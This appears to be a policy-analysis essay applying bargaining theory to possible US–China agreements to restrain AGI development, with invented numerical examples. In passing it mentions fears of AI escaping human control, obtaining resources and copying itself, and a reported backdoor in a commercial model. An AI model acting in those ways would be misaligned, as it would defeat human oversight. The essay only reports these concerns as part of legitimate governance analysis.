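# Can rivals who value AGI differently trade restraint? The gains-from-trade argument and its limits

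## The claim and the objection

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most economically and militarily important mental work at least as well as people. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and people in and around both governments have argued for some years about whether the two countries could agree to slow that work down. One argument, from elementary economics, is that if one power cares much more about AGI than the other, the one that cares less should ask for little in return for holding back, so the two should easily reach a deal. The objection is that a state with little interest in AGI also gains little when its rival holds back, so it has little reason to accept limits that bind them both.

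Definitions of AGI differ in their details, but most of those used in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) require at least human-level performance on tasks that matter, over a general range of tasks and with some autonomy. A country can want the benefits of AI without wanting AGI. Frontier development means building AI systems more capable than any that exist, which is different from applying existing ones. A factory that uses last year's model to schedule its machines, for example, is not doing frontier development. Restraint means slowing, capping or stopping one's own frontier development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and points out that even a cap below current practice would not halt progress, because better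 data and algorithms would keep improving the results.

The question has become practical. In July 2026, according to the US think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on Washington to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The same month the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scheme for a verified slowdown under joint American and Chinese control (summarised in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged the two countries to slow down together, but that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping seemed uninterested. The two presidents then met in Washington and agreed to open a channel for serious incidents and to hold a dialogue on "super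 intelligence", the term both sides agreed to use for AI in general (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The announcement did not include limits on development.

### The claim

Suppose a woman owns a parking space but no car, and uses the space to store garden furniture, which is worth about $20 a month to her. Her neighbour drives to work and would pay up to $150 a month for it. Any rent between $20 and $150 leaves both of them better off than no deal, and economists call this the bargaining range. The surplus is their combined gain from the deal, by their own estimates, and here it is $130 a month however they split it. It exists only because they value the space differently. If the owner also drove to work and valued the space at $150 a month, no rent would leave both of them better off.

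In the AI case, the freedom to build frontier AI takes the place of the parking space. The low-valuing state wants AI mostly for its factories, schools and hospitals, and existing systems are good enough for most of that, so it would lose little by giving up frontier development. Its rival, the high-valuing state, thinks AGI may decide which country leads the world. It would gain a great deal from knowing that the other had stopped, since it could take more care over its own systems and worry less about coming second. The difference between the low-valuing state's small loss and the high-valuing state's large gain creates a wide bargaining range. The high-valuing state should therefore be able to buy agreement with a modest side payment, which means anything of value given for agreement other than restraint itself, such as money, market access or technology.

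No single published work seems to set out this whole argument, though its parts appear separately. The fullest case for the premise is *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies frontier AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke. They argue that Beijing wants AI for economic development, that its leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and that the two countries therefore have much more room to cooperate than most people in Washington suppose. They see that room in China's work on AI governance and its appetite for joint work on risks. They do not argue that Beijing would accept little in return for restraint because it has little use for AGI.

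An opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative US news organisation, comes closer to describing an actual bargain. It argues that China's Communist Party does not want superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and only fears that it needs it to compete, and asks what would happen if someone offered the Party a deal. This is almost the claim, except that a state that builds something only because its rival is building it is not indifferent to what its rival does.

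In his post on Plan A, Alexander writes that if powerful AI is close, "there's a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". This surplus comes from how much good AI could do, not from any difference in how much two states want it. He argues that China has reason to sign because it shares many American worries and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The second reason applies only to a state that minds losing.

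### The objection

In the parking example, the neighbour paid in money, which the owner could spend on anything. Suppose he instead offers her a permit for a car park across town. She has no car, so the permit is worth nothing to her, and she turns the offer down even though she would give up her space for $20.

Reciprocal limits, under which each state gives restraint and receives it in return, look more like the permit than like the rent. A government that thinks AGI remote or overrated loses little by promising not to build it. But it also has little fear of a rival's AGI, so the rival's promise is worth little to it. Meanwhile, the agreement would bring foreign inspectors into its data centres and constrain what its companies may train, and rules written for frontier AI could also catch ordinary uses. These burdens are the same whatever the government thinks of AGI. If they outweigh the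 small benefit it gets from its rival's restraint, then a reciprocal deal with no added payment falls outside the bargaining range, and it is sensible for the government to decline.

Alexander also supplies the premise for this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post mostly about American regulation. He thinks Beijing accepts that its models will trail by one or two years while it catches up in chip production, and plans to win by getting AI into robots, drones and factories first. If Chinese leaders believed in superintelligence, he argues, they would not be so "blasé" about a lead of that size. He does not apply this to treaties, but it suggests that a government relaxed about an American lead will not give up much to have Washington surrender it.

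The refusal appears most plainly in Rapley (2026), *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, written on the eve of the September summit. According to Rapley, the Chinese authorities say that the United States is welcome to slow its own AI if the technology frightens it, but that Beijing does not intend to slow down for that reason. Rapley still finds Beijing more serious than Washington about AI's dangers in many respects. He explains the refusal by saying that the breakthrough Americans worry about, AI that speeds up its own development, does not yet look imminent in China, and he describes Washington as running sprints while Beijing runs a marathon.

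However, such a refusal is weak evidence of indifference, because a state that cared a great deal might also refuse. The US defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and in the hardware to run them, and that its best outcome is for everyone else to slow down while it speeds up. According to *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the main driver of Beijing's AI priorities is the risk of falling further behind the United States. A government in that position would gain plenty from American restraint but would prefer not to give anything up in return.

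There is also a direct reply to the objection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) judges that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, but that it still has a vital interest in averting a race. The objection treats these judgments as incompatible, which would be right only if China did not mind a rival getting what it does not want for itself. If Chinese leaders do not want to build superintelligence but think an American one could escape control and harm everybody, American restraint is worth a lot to them.

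Such an interest may not be enough for a deal. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, Friedman distinguishes a shared interest from an "incentive-compatible bargain", which each party would choose to keep given its own aims. Washington and Beijing could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead and who inspects military-linked sites. Friedman adds that inspection cannot create a bargaining range where one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control, so this objection does not depend on their being indifferent to it.

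### Four kinds of deal

The claim and the objection can both be right because people use "a deal" to mean different kinds of agreement, four of which are worth distinguishing.

| Deal | Who holds back | What the low-valuing state receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal limits without payment | Both states | Its rival's restraint |
| Reciprocal limits with payment | Both states | Its rival's restraint and a side payment |
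| One-sided restraint, bought by the rival | The low-valuing state alone | A side payment |
| Conditional agreement | Both states, but only after a defined sign of approaching AGI | Its rival's restraint, if AGI comes near |

The objection is strongest against reciprocal limits without payment, the form closest to a classic arms control treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft of reciprocal limits. Under this draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that stops the advance toward superintelligence, and each keeps its own means of checking that the other complies. Proposals can easily overlook how such a treaty would fare between states with very different opinions of AI. Finke notes that signatories may believe more or less strongly in AI's risks and benefits, but assumes for the analysis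 that they hold similar beliefs about the economic benefits and see the risk as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s.

Adding a side payment answers part of the objection, since the low-valuing state now receives something it can use. But under reciprocal limits, the high-valuing state must make that payment and also give up its own frontier development, which by assumption it prizes. It may find these terms unacceptable if it wants AGI mainly for what AGI could do, but very favorable if it wants AGI mainly to avoid coming second.

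The true counterpart of the parking space is a deal in which only one rival restrains itself and the other compensates it for doing so. The claim is most likely to hold for deals of this kind. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is roughly such a deal: most members forgo nuclear weapons, five keep them, and those that forgo them get access to civilian nuclear technology. The obvious risk is compensating a state for giving up something it would never have done anyway.

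One-sided restraint need not fall on the state that cares less about AGI, and a threat can secure it without any compensation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company, with government help, has built a system able to do almost all remote work. China threatens war if American development continues, and the two governments settle on a mostly one-directional agreement in which China checks that the United States is moving slowly. Although the United States is the one restraining itself, it might also give China older models or a share of American growth.

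*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional agreement that would limit AI development only if models come too close to being able to cause global threats. A government that expects AGI never to arrive, or not for decades, expects these limits never to apply to it, so it seems to give up little by signing. If it is wrong, it will by then have reasons to want its rival bound as well. This weakens the objection somewhat, though a sceptical government might still ask why it should negotiate over something it does not expect.

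### Why the United States gets the role of the state that cares more

Either country could in principle be the high-valuing or the low-valuing one, but most writers cast the United States as high-valuing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in The Wire China, cite chief executives who predict AGI within a few years and warn of ruin if China builds it first, and prominent think tanks and commissions that want a Manhattan Project for AGI. They also cite export controls on chips, which the Biden administration reportedly designed partly to maintain a lead in AGI, but describe the Trump administration as more sceptical about AGI so far. Much of the American enthusiasm therefore comes from companies, whereas a treaty partner has to deal with the government.

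The usual evidence about China is what its government says it wants. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to boost a wide range of industries and services, not AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says more cautiously that AGI is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet", but is moving up Beijing's list of priorities.

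Some specialists reject outright the assumption that China places a low value on AGI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, calls the pursuit of AGI a top-priority project within the Party's technology planning. If Johnson is right, neither country values AGI so little that it would accept restraint in exchange for a small concession, and neither is so indifferent that it would gain nothing from a rival's promise. They are in the more familiar position of rivals who want the same thing.

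## What it means for a state to value AGI

Johnson and Chan disagree about whether China values AGI, partly because "value" can mean different things. One government may think AGI is very unlikely but would be enormously important if it came. Another may have no wish to build AGI but still dread an American one. Neither would spend much on frontier development, so both might look indifferent from outside, but they would respond very differently to a draft treaty. Splitting "valuing AGI" into six quantities helps distinguish such cases.

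### Six quantities

The first is *p*, the government's own estimate of the probability that AGI would arrive during the agreement if nobody held back. This depends on how long the agreement lasts. A government that puts the chance at 5% over five years may put it much higher over thirty.

Three more quantities matter only if AGI turns out to be possible in that time. *V* is what the state then expects to gain from its own frontier development, in wealth, military strength or prestige. It is an average over the ways the race might go, so a state that expects to come second has a lower *V* than one that expects to win, even if both value winning equally. *D* is what the state expects to lose from its rival's development, for example because the rival could break into its networks or take over its export markets. *R* is the loss from shared catastrophe that the state expects mutual restraint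 to avert, such as the harm to both countries if an AI system escaped human control. *R* is separate from *D* because winning the race might spare a state *D* but does not protect it from *R*.

The last two quantities are burdens that the agreement places on the state whether or not AGI ever arrives. The first, *a*, covers the ordinary AI benefits that the state loses under the limits, such as better software for its hospitals. The second, *f*, covers fixed burdens such as admitting inspectors and losing some secrecy.

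The following values are invented and are not estimates for China or the United States. The points stand for money, so a state that expects to lose 60 points would pay up to 60 to prevent the loss.

| Quantity | Low-valuing state | High-valuing state |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of AGI during the agreement | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| *V*, gain from its own development | 50 | 70 |
| *D*, loss from its rival's development | 60 | 60 |
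| *R*, shared catastrophe averted | 30 | 30 |
| *a*, ordinary benefits lost | 3 | 3 |
| *f*, fixed costs | 1 | 1 |

Each government has to multiply *V*, *D* and *R* by its own *p*. For the low-valuing state, its own development is worth 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points, the expected loss from its rival's development is 3 points, and the expected loss from the catastrophe is 1.5. The corresponding figures for the high-valuing state are 42, 36 and 18. Almost all of this difference comes from *p*. If the low-valuing state adopted its rival's estimate of 0.6, its own development would be worth 30 points to it, even though what it wants would not have changed.

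### Four states that might look indifferent

The low-valuing state in the table thinks AGI is far off. It may agree that AGI would transform the world, but it multiplies every consequence by a small *p*. It would give up frontier development for little in return and would not offer much for its rival to do the same. It would stay indifferent only while it held that forecast, which one impressive demonstration could change in weeks.

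A state that expects to copy the leader cheaply has a small *V*, even if it is quite sure that AGI is coming, because frontier work of its own would add little to what it can get by copying. It might train its models on the outputs of its rival's, which is known as distillation, or wait for researchers abroad to publish their methods. Its *D* may even be negative. If it expects to gain 20 points from its rival's AGI, then *D* is −20, and a treaty that stops the rival would take away that gain. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, calls such a second-mover advantage "plausible and significant" but leaves it out of its model of the race.

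Chinese companies show some sign of this attitude. Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen experts for *How China Thinks About AI*. One of them, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend). But Chan told the House committee that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories have also made innovations of their own.

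Suppose instead that a government fears loss of control and does not want the prize. Its *V* is close to zero, its *R* is large, and its *p* may be as high as anyone's. It loses almost nothing by stopping and gains a great deal if its rival stops too, so it might well sign reciprocal limits without payment. An observer looking only at its research budget could not tell it apart from the government that thinks AGI is far off.

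The remaining case is a state that wants applications, such as better robots, medicines and factory software, and reaches the frontier as a by-product. It is indifferent to AGI itself, so its *V* is small. But its *a* may be 20 rather than 3, because a cap on frontier training would hold back the products it does want, so it would want a lot in return for restraint. Its rival will see excellent models coming out of the state's laboratories and may conclude that the state is racing.

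Both the claim and the objection require a state that would lose little by giving up its own development and gain little if its rival stopped. Only the state that thinks AGI is far off fits that description.

### How likely the two governments think AGI is

Governments sign treaties, so their estimates matter more here than their companies' estimates. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers regard current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written in early 2025 as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, favours the sceptic because there was no clear evidence that senior Chinese policymakers expected AGI soon. The sceptic cites, for example, a funding round in which the industry ministry listed AGI next to the metaverse and aimed for data centres of 1,024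 chips, when American companies were building clusters of around 100,000.

Official Chinese texts are hard to use as evidence because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, used the term in the spring of 2023 when it called for the technology's development. According to ChinaTalk, an article in the *People's Daily* then explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, as opposed to specialised AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that AI Plus, the main national plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI, and that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao,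 Sun and colleagues, 2026) that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. That seems to conflict with the Five-Year Plan, unless the phrase there means something more modest.

Johnson translates the same term as AGI and finds it in many programmes, including a Beijing research institute founded in 2020 and a Shanghai initiative of April 2025. So some of the dispute about China's aims is about translation. Johnson also cites evidence that does not depend on the term, such as Xi's instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That shows great ambition, but a government can be that ambitious about AI and still think AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

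The American estimate seems to depend on who is in office. According to Transformer, it became popular in Washington under Joe Biden to think that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Trump's later switch to the term "super intelligence" is little evidence about *p*, since it is only a new name for AI. China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the new usage, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). A *p* of 0.6 probably fits the American laboratories and some of Biden's officials better than it fits Krishnan.

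The heads of Chinese laboratories talk about AGI much more like their American counterparts than like their own government. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as saying "Our destination is AGI" and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot as calling it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Johnson reports that by September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was describing AGI as a certainty and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. But Baidu's Robin Li has said that the most powerful AI is still far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

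These statements are not good evidence of the government's views. An AI expert from a leading Chinese university told a meeting in Tokyo that the big companies are pursuing AGI, but that the idea doesn't drive Party policy or the investment decisions of the many entrepreneurs and local governments building Chinese AI from the bottom up (Kulacki 2025, *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*).

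Chinese companies' lower spending also suggests weaker belief in AGI, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In his testimony, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. A company that did not believe in AGI would spend less, but so would one that could not buy the chips or raise the money, and Chan says that Chinese laboratories have trouble doing both. ChinaTalk's sceptic answers that China had plenty of chips, over a million new ones in 2024 by some estimates, but had scattered them among small and often underused clusters. Transformer likewise finds no move by Beijing to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need.

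### What each expects to gain

Much of the gain from AGI would come from using it after somebody has built it. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically make a state geopolitically dominant, because the state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and might fail to do so. Abraham and colleagues combine the benefits of building AGI and of spreading it through the economy into a single payoff, which is the same for both countries. They acknowledge that the two could be separated and that countries might pursue them as different strategies. They cite evidence that the United States may care more about developing frontier models, and China more about adopting such models widely.

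If that is right, China's *V* could be fairly low even though its government is very keen on AI, because it can adopt models that others have built. A freeze on new models in both countries would then leave China with fewer to adopt, so its position looks more like the copier's than like that of an indifferent state.

*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) contrasts the American view that the first nation to reach true superintelligence "wins everything" with Beijing's aim of integrating AI across 90% of its economy by 2030. But the article also reports that both governments believe whichever country has the most powerful AI will come out ahead economically and militarily in the coming decades. A government that believed this would not have a low *V*.

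The adoption drive shows most directly that Beijing wants applications. This is evidence about *a* but does not settle *V*, though the drive is usually cited as evidence that Beijing cares little about AGI. Johnson thinks the Party treats frontier breakthroughs and wide deployment as parts of one strategy that support each other. The American side is also less single-minded than its reputation suggests. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan aims at "global dominance", but Transformer describes the wide adoption of American technology as the plan's main route to it. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's.

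### What each fears

Chinese leaders show less alarm than one would expect if they thought an American AGI both likely and dangerous. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, recounts a question that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University put to a panel in Washington. Krejsa said that anyone in Xi's position who listened to the frontier laboratories would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable, and asked why it had not been more destabilising. The panel largely left the question unanswered. Xi's calm could mean that his *p* is low, that his *D* is low because he expects China to catch up quickly, or that China is alarmed but has no good way to respond.

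Chinese officials have since become more open about the danger from American models. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American systems, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger the computer networks that China's essential services depend on, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). These models are not AGI, but a minister who worries about them would presumably worry more about their successors. His warning makes it harder to argue that China's *D* is small.

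Some American officials talk as though their *D* were almost unlimited. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thompson also interviewed, summarises Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view as "it's all over" if America loses AI to China, because a Chinese superintelligence could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan adds that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept. Setting *D* at 60 for both states leaves out any such difference in fear.

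Accounts conflict on how Beijing views the risk of a shared catastrophe. VandeHei writes that China is not alarmed by "humanity-ending rogue AI" and that the regime worries most about AI turning against it. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly writes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. Yet China's internet regulator has included loss of control in its AI safety framework since 2024. The regulator wrote in the first version that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, and in the 2025 version it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

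These accounts are easier to reconcile if *R* includes only the harm that mutual restraint would avert. People can spread disinformation and organise unrest with existing models, and a halt to frontier development would not take those models away. A government can therefore be very worried about AI and still have a small *R*.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This is the kind of catastrophe that restraint might prevent, and according to Sheehan, no Chinese publication of comparable authority had written about existential risk so strongly before. However, the article did not call for a slowdown, and it may reflect only the journal's opinion rather than a change in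 policy.

The American record is no clearer. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an executive order and a memorandum of June 2026 that treat AI safety as a national security issue, with particular attention to cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and malicious use. In November, Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". There is no good evidence that either government's *R* is larger, so treating the two as equal is a reasonable simplification.

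### What limits would cost

China's economic planning agency claims that AI has reached more than 80% of the country's key industries, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The agency plans to extend it further up to 2030, giving priority to uses such as mining, work at height and disaster response. Much of this can presumably run on existing models, which would make *a* small if the limits applied only to frontier models.

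American Affairs, a US policy journal, says that perhaps the most influential Chinese view treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. But it also describes a Chinese school that expects AGI to come from "embodied" AI, meaning robots and vehicles that improve through contact with the physical world, and doubts that ever larger language models will get there. If this school is right, a treaty against AGI would have to restrict advanced robotics, which Chan calls a key priority for Chinese policymakers. China's *a* would then be far above 3. The American *a* may be too, because companies that have put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres expect to sell the services of better models, and a cap would make some of that investment worthless.

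There is less evidence about *f* than about anything else. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, in a contribution to Xiao and colleagues, writes that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are so sensitive that mutual transparency will be hard to achieve in the near term. Sun is writing about military AI, but inspectors would face the same difficulty at any data centre that also served the armed forces. China's standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, according to The Straits Times. However, Beijing has not followed Anthropic in proposing independent monitors inside AI companies.

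Distrust probably raises *f* for both countries. Xiao writes that a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model, and that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Governments this suspicious of each other's software would be reluctant to admit each other's inspectors, so an *f* of 1 is likely too low.

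### How far the gap still exists

The main evidence that a wide gap remains is that the Chinese leadership has not centralised computing power or made AGI a national target, and CNAS thinks that AGI might never become its guiding aim. Sheehan explains this by saying that Americans fit every new development into a story about whether AGI is close, while China's leaders look at the evidence without that story in mind. Other evidence suggests the gap is closing from both sides. Thompson finds that experts are less certain than they were that China is uninterested in AGI, Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies are more serious about it than most people believe, and the *Qiushi* article suggests that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached the Party's own theorists. In the United States, some of Trump's advisers have been openly sceptical that AGI is near. In the LessWrong post, jacquesthibs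 has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, which would raise their *p* while keeping *V*, *D* and *R* below what American laboratories expect. A gap between the two governments probably remains, but the evidence does not support anything like the example's twelvefold difference in *p*, and the gap between the leading companies looks even smaller.

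## How unequal valuations make a deal possible, and what sets its price

In an article adapted from their 2006 book *3-D Negotiation*, the negotiation scholars Lax and Sebenius argue that differences between the parties are at least as useful as the common ground negotiators are often told to look for, because each party can give up what matters less to it for what matters more. When Egypt and Israel negotiated over the Sinai, no boundary line suited both of them. But Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, so they settled on a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag.

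Lax and Sebenius find that other kinds of difference create the same opportunity. If a company's owner expects it to do well and a buyer is sceptical, they can agree on a fixed sum now and a further payment that depends on the company's results. A party that minds risk less can insure one that minds it more. An impatient party can take most of the early money while a patient one takes more in total over a longer period. In the running example, the state that expects AGI soon needs its rival to stop now, but the rival could accept payment over decades.

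In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase explains how one party might pay another to stop doing something. He imagines a farmer who makes a $2 profit from land next to a ranch, whose cattle destroy $3 worth of his crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the rancher would rather pay the farmer anything less than $3 to leave the land unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything more than $2. If the law doesn't make the rancher pay, the farmer has to pay him if he wants fewer cattle. Coase argues that the more valuable activity continues under either law, and that the law only decides who pays whom.

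Medema (2020) gives a modern statement of this result, known as the Coase theorem. If the parties are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. For the outcome to be the same whoever starts with the rights, further conditions must hold, including that the parties' wealth does not limit how much they can offer.

No treaty stops the United States or China from building frontier AI, so each is like the rancher who owes nothing for the damage. If one wants the other to stop, it has to offer something.

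### The bargaining range that comes from war

The best-known bargaining range in international relations comes from the cost of war rather than from unequal valuations. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight costly wars when they could settle beforehand. Suppose two states dispute $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

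More generally, let *w* be the probability that state A would win a war, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be each side's costs of fighting, as fractions of what is at stake. If neither state likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between *w* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *w* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In the example, this range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

Both states in this example value the $100 equally. They gain from a settlement only because it saves them the $40 they would have spent fighting. The driver and the owner of the parking space gain because they value the space differently, and neither has threatened the other. Fearon's result therefore does not show that a state's indifference to AGI makes a deal easier.

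Unequal valuations do affect Fearon's range, to the disadvantage of the state that cares less. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the benefits of winning, so they are large for a state that has little to gain, even if the war would do it little damage. Suppose the disputed $100 is worth only $40 to state B. An even chance of $40, less the $20 cost of fighting, is worth nothing, so B would give up the whole sum to avoid a war. The owner of the parking space also cares little about the space, but she can hold out for a good rent because nothing bad happens to her if the talks fail. Whether caring less helps or hurts a state depends on what its rival can do to it if they don't agree.

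Fearon thinks few disputes are truly indivisible, because states can add money or concessions on other issues. A deal may therefore be possible even if a state cannot sell half of its place in the AGI race. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon keener to sell Louisiana, so payment and threats can work together. But Fearon notes that nationalism has made it harder for leaders to trade territory. A government that sold its frontier AI programme to a rival might face similar nationalist anger at home.

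### Buying one state's restraint

In the running example, the high-valuing state could pay the low-valuing state to stop. The low-valuing state, as the seller, would need at least 6.5 points in return: 2.5 for its own development, 3 for lost ordinary benefits and 1 for fixed costs.

The buyer avoids the 36-point loss it expects from its rival's development. It gains nothing on *R*, the shared catastrophe, because it keeps building and that danger remains. If the seller would otherwise have kept building, any price between 6.5 and 36 points leaves both states better off by their own estimates, with a total surplus of 29.5 points.

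This surplus depends almost entirely on differences between the two states, and most of it comes from their factual disagreement about how likely AGI is to arrive. If the seller shared the buyer's estimate of a 0.6 chance, it would need at least 0.6 × 50 + 4 = 34 points, and the range would shrink to between 34 and 36. If it also expected to gain 70 points from its own development, as the buyer does, it would need 46 and there would be no deal.

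Real bargains also cost something to make and enforce. Coase lists the costs of finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up the contract and inspecting to make sure that everyone keeps to it, and he warns that they prevent many deals that would otherwise be worth making. For AI, inspection is likely to be the largest of these costs. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections of its weapons because it thought the Americans would use them to spy. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied this, Nikita Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese will go for the cheese. Inspectors in a leading AI company's data centres would also be tempted to spy. Still, the surplus in the example is large enough that the seller's fixed costs could rise from 1 point to 30 and there would still be a price that suited both states.

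A more serious problem is that the buyer might not keep its promises once it has AGI and the seller does not. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. He thinks a country that built it alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which no other country could hold it to earlier agreements. One reader who had looked into this question replied that the chance was below 10%, because a rival's nuclear forces would be so hard to disable. If Delaney is right, the seller should ask for its money in advance. But a buyer worried about cheating would want to pay in instalments, so that it could stop paying if the seller secretly resumed work.

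This problem matters less to a seller that thinks AGI is far off. Suppose a seller that stopped would lose a further 100 points if its rival then built AGI. At a probability of 0.05, this adds only 5 points to the lowest price it would accept. At 0.6 it adds 60, which raises that price above what the buyer would pay. The political scientist Dustin Tingley reaches the related conclusion that, in bargaining generally, an actor who could be in a weaker position later has more reason to choose a wasteful conflict now if it cares more about the future. One-sided restraint is therefore easiest to buy from a government that does not take AGI seriously, but such a government might change its mind after the sale.

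### Whether the price would be low

The claim that a deal should be cheap assumes a price near the bottom of the range. In an ordinary market, competition among sellers often pushes the price down to that level. If dozens of people on the street had empty parking spaces, the driver could go from one to the next until somebody accepted a little over $20. But a state that fears one particular rival can buy restraint only from that rival, which knows this and can ask for a share of what the buyer gains.

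In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing such gains. He started from a few conditions that a reasonable division should meet, such as leaving no possible gain unused and treating the parties alike if their positions are alike. He proved that only one rule meets them all, which is to choose the terms that maximize the product of the two parties' gains. At a price of 10 points, the seller in the example gains 3.5 and the buyer gains 26, so the product is 91. At 21.25, each gains 14.75 and the product reaches its maximum of about 218. When the parties can transfer money freely, as here, Nash's rule splits the surplus equally.

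A price of 21.25 is more than three times what stopping costs the seller and more than half of what the deal is worth to the buyer, so "cheap" is not a good description from either side.

The equal split is halfway between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, so each extra point the buyer is willing to pay adds half a point to the price. If the buyer raised its estimate of the chance of AGI from 0.6 to 0.9, its maximum would rise to 54 and the price would rise from 21.25 to 30.25. The seller's low interest in AGI makes a deal possible, but even less interest would barely lower the price. If the seller became certain that AGI would not arrive, its minimum would fall from 6.5 to 4 and the price would fall only from 21.25 to 20.

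Nash's rule does not predict what negotiators will do. Coase says only that the payment depends on how shrewd the two bargainers are. He and later writers discuss three things that could raise or lower the price within the range: how patient the parties are, what they can do without a deal, and how much they know about each other.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the role of patience in bargaining in 1982. Two parties take turns making offers, and each rejection delays the deal. Each party therefore offers just enough that the other would rather accept than wait to make a counter-offer. A patient party loses little by waiting, so its rival has to offer it more. If the offers follow one another quickly, each party's share of the surplus is proportional to the other's impatience, so a party whose rival is twice as impatient gets two thirds.

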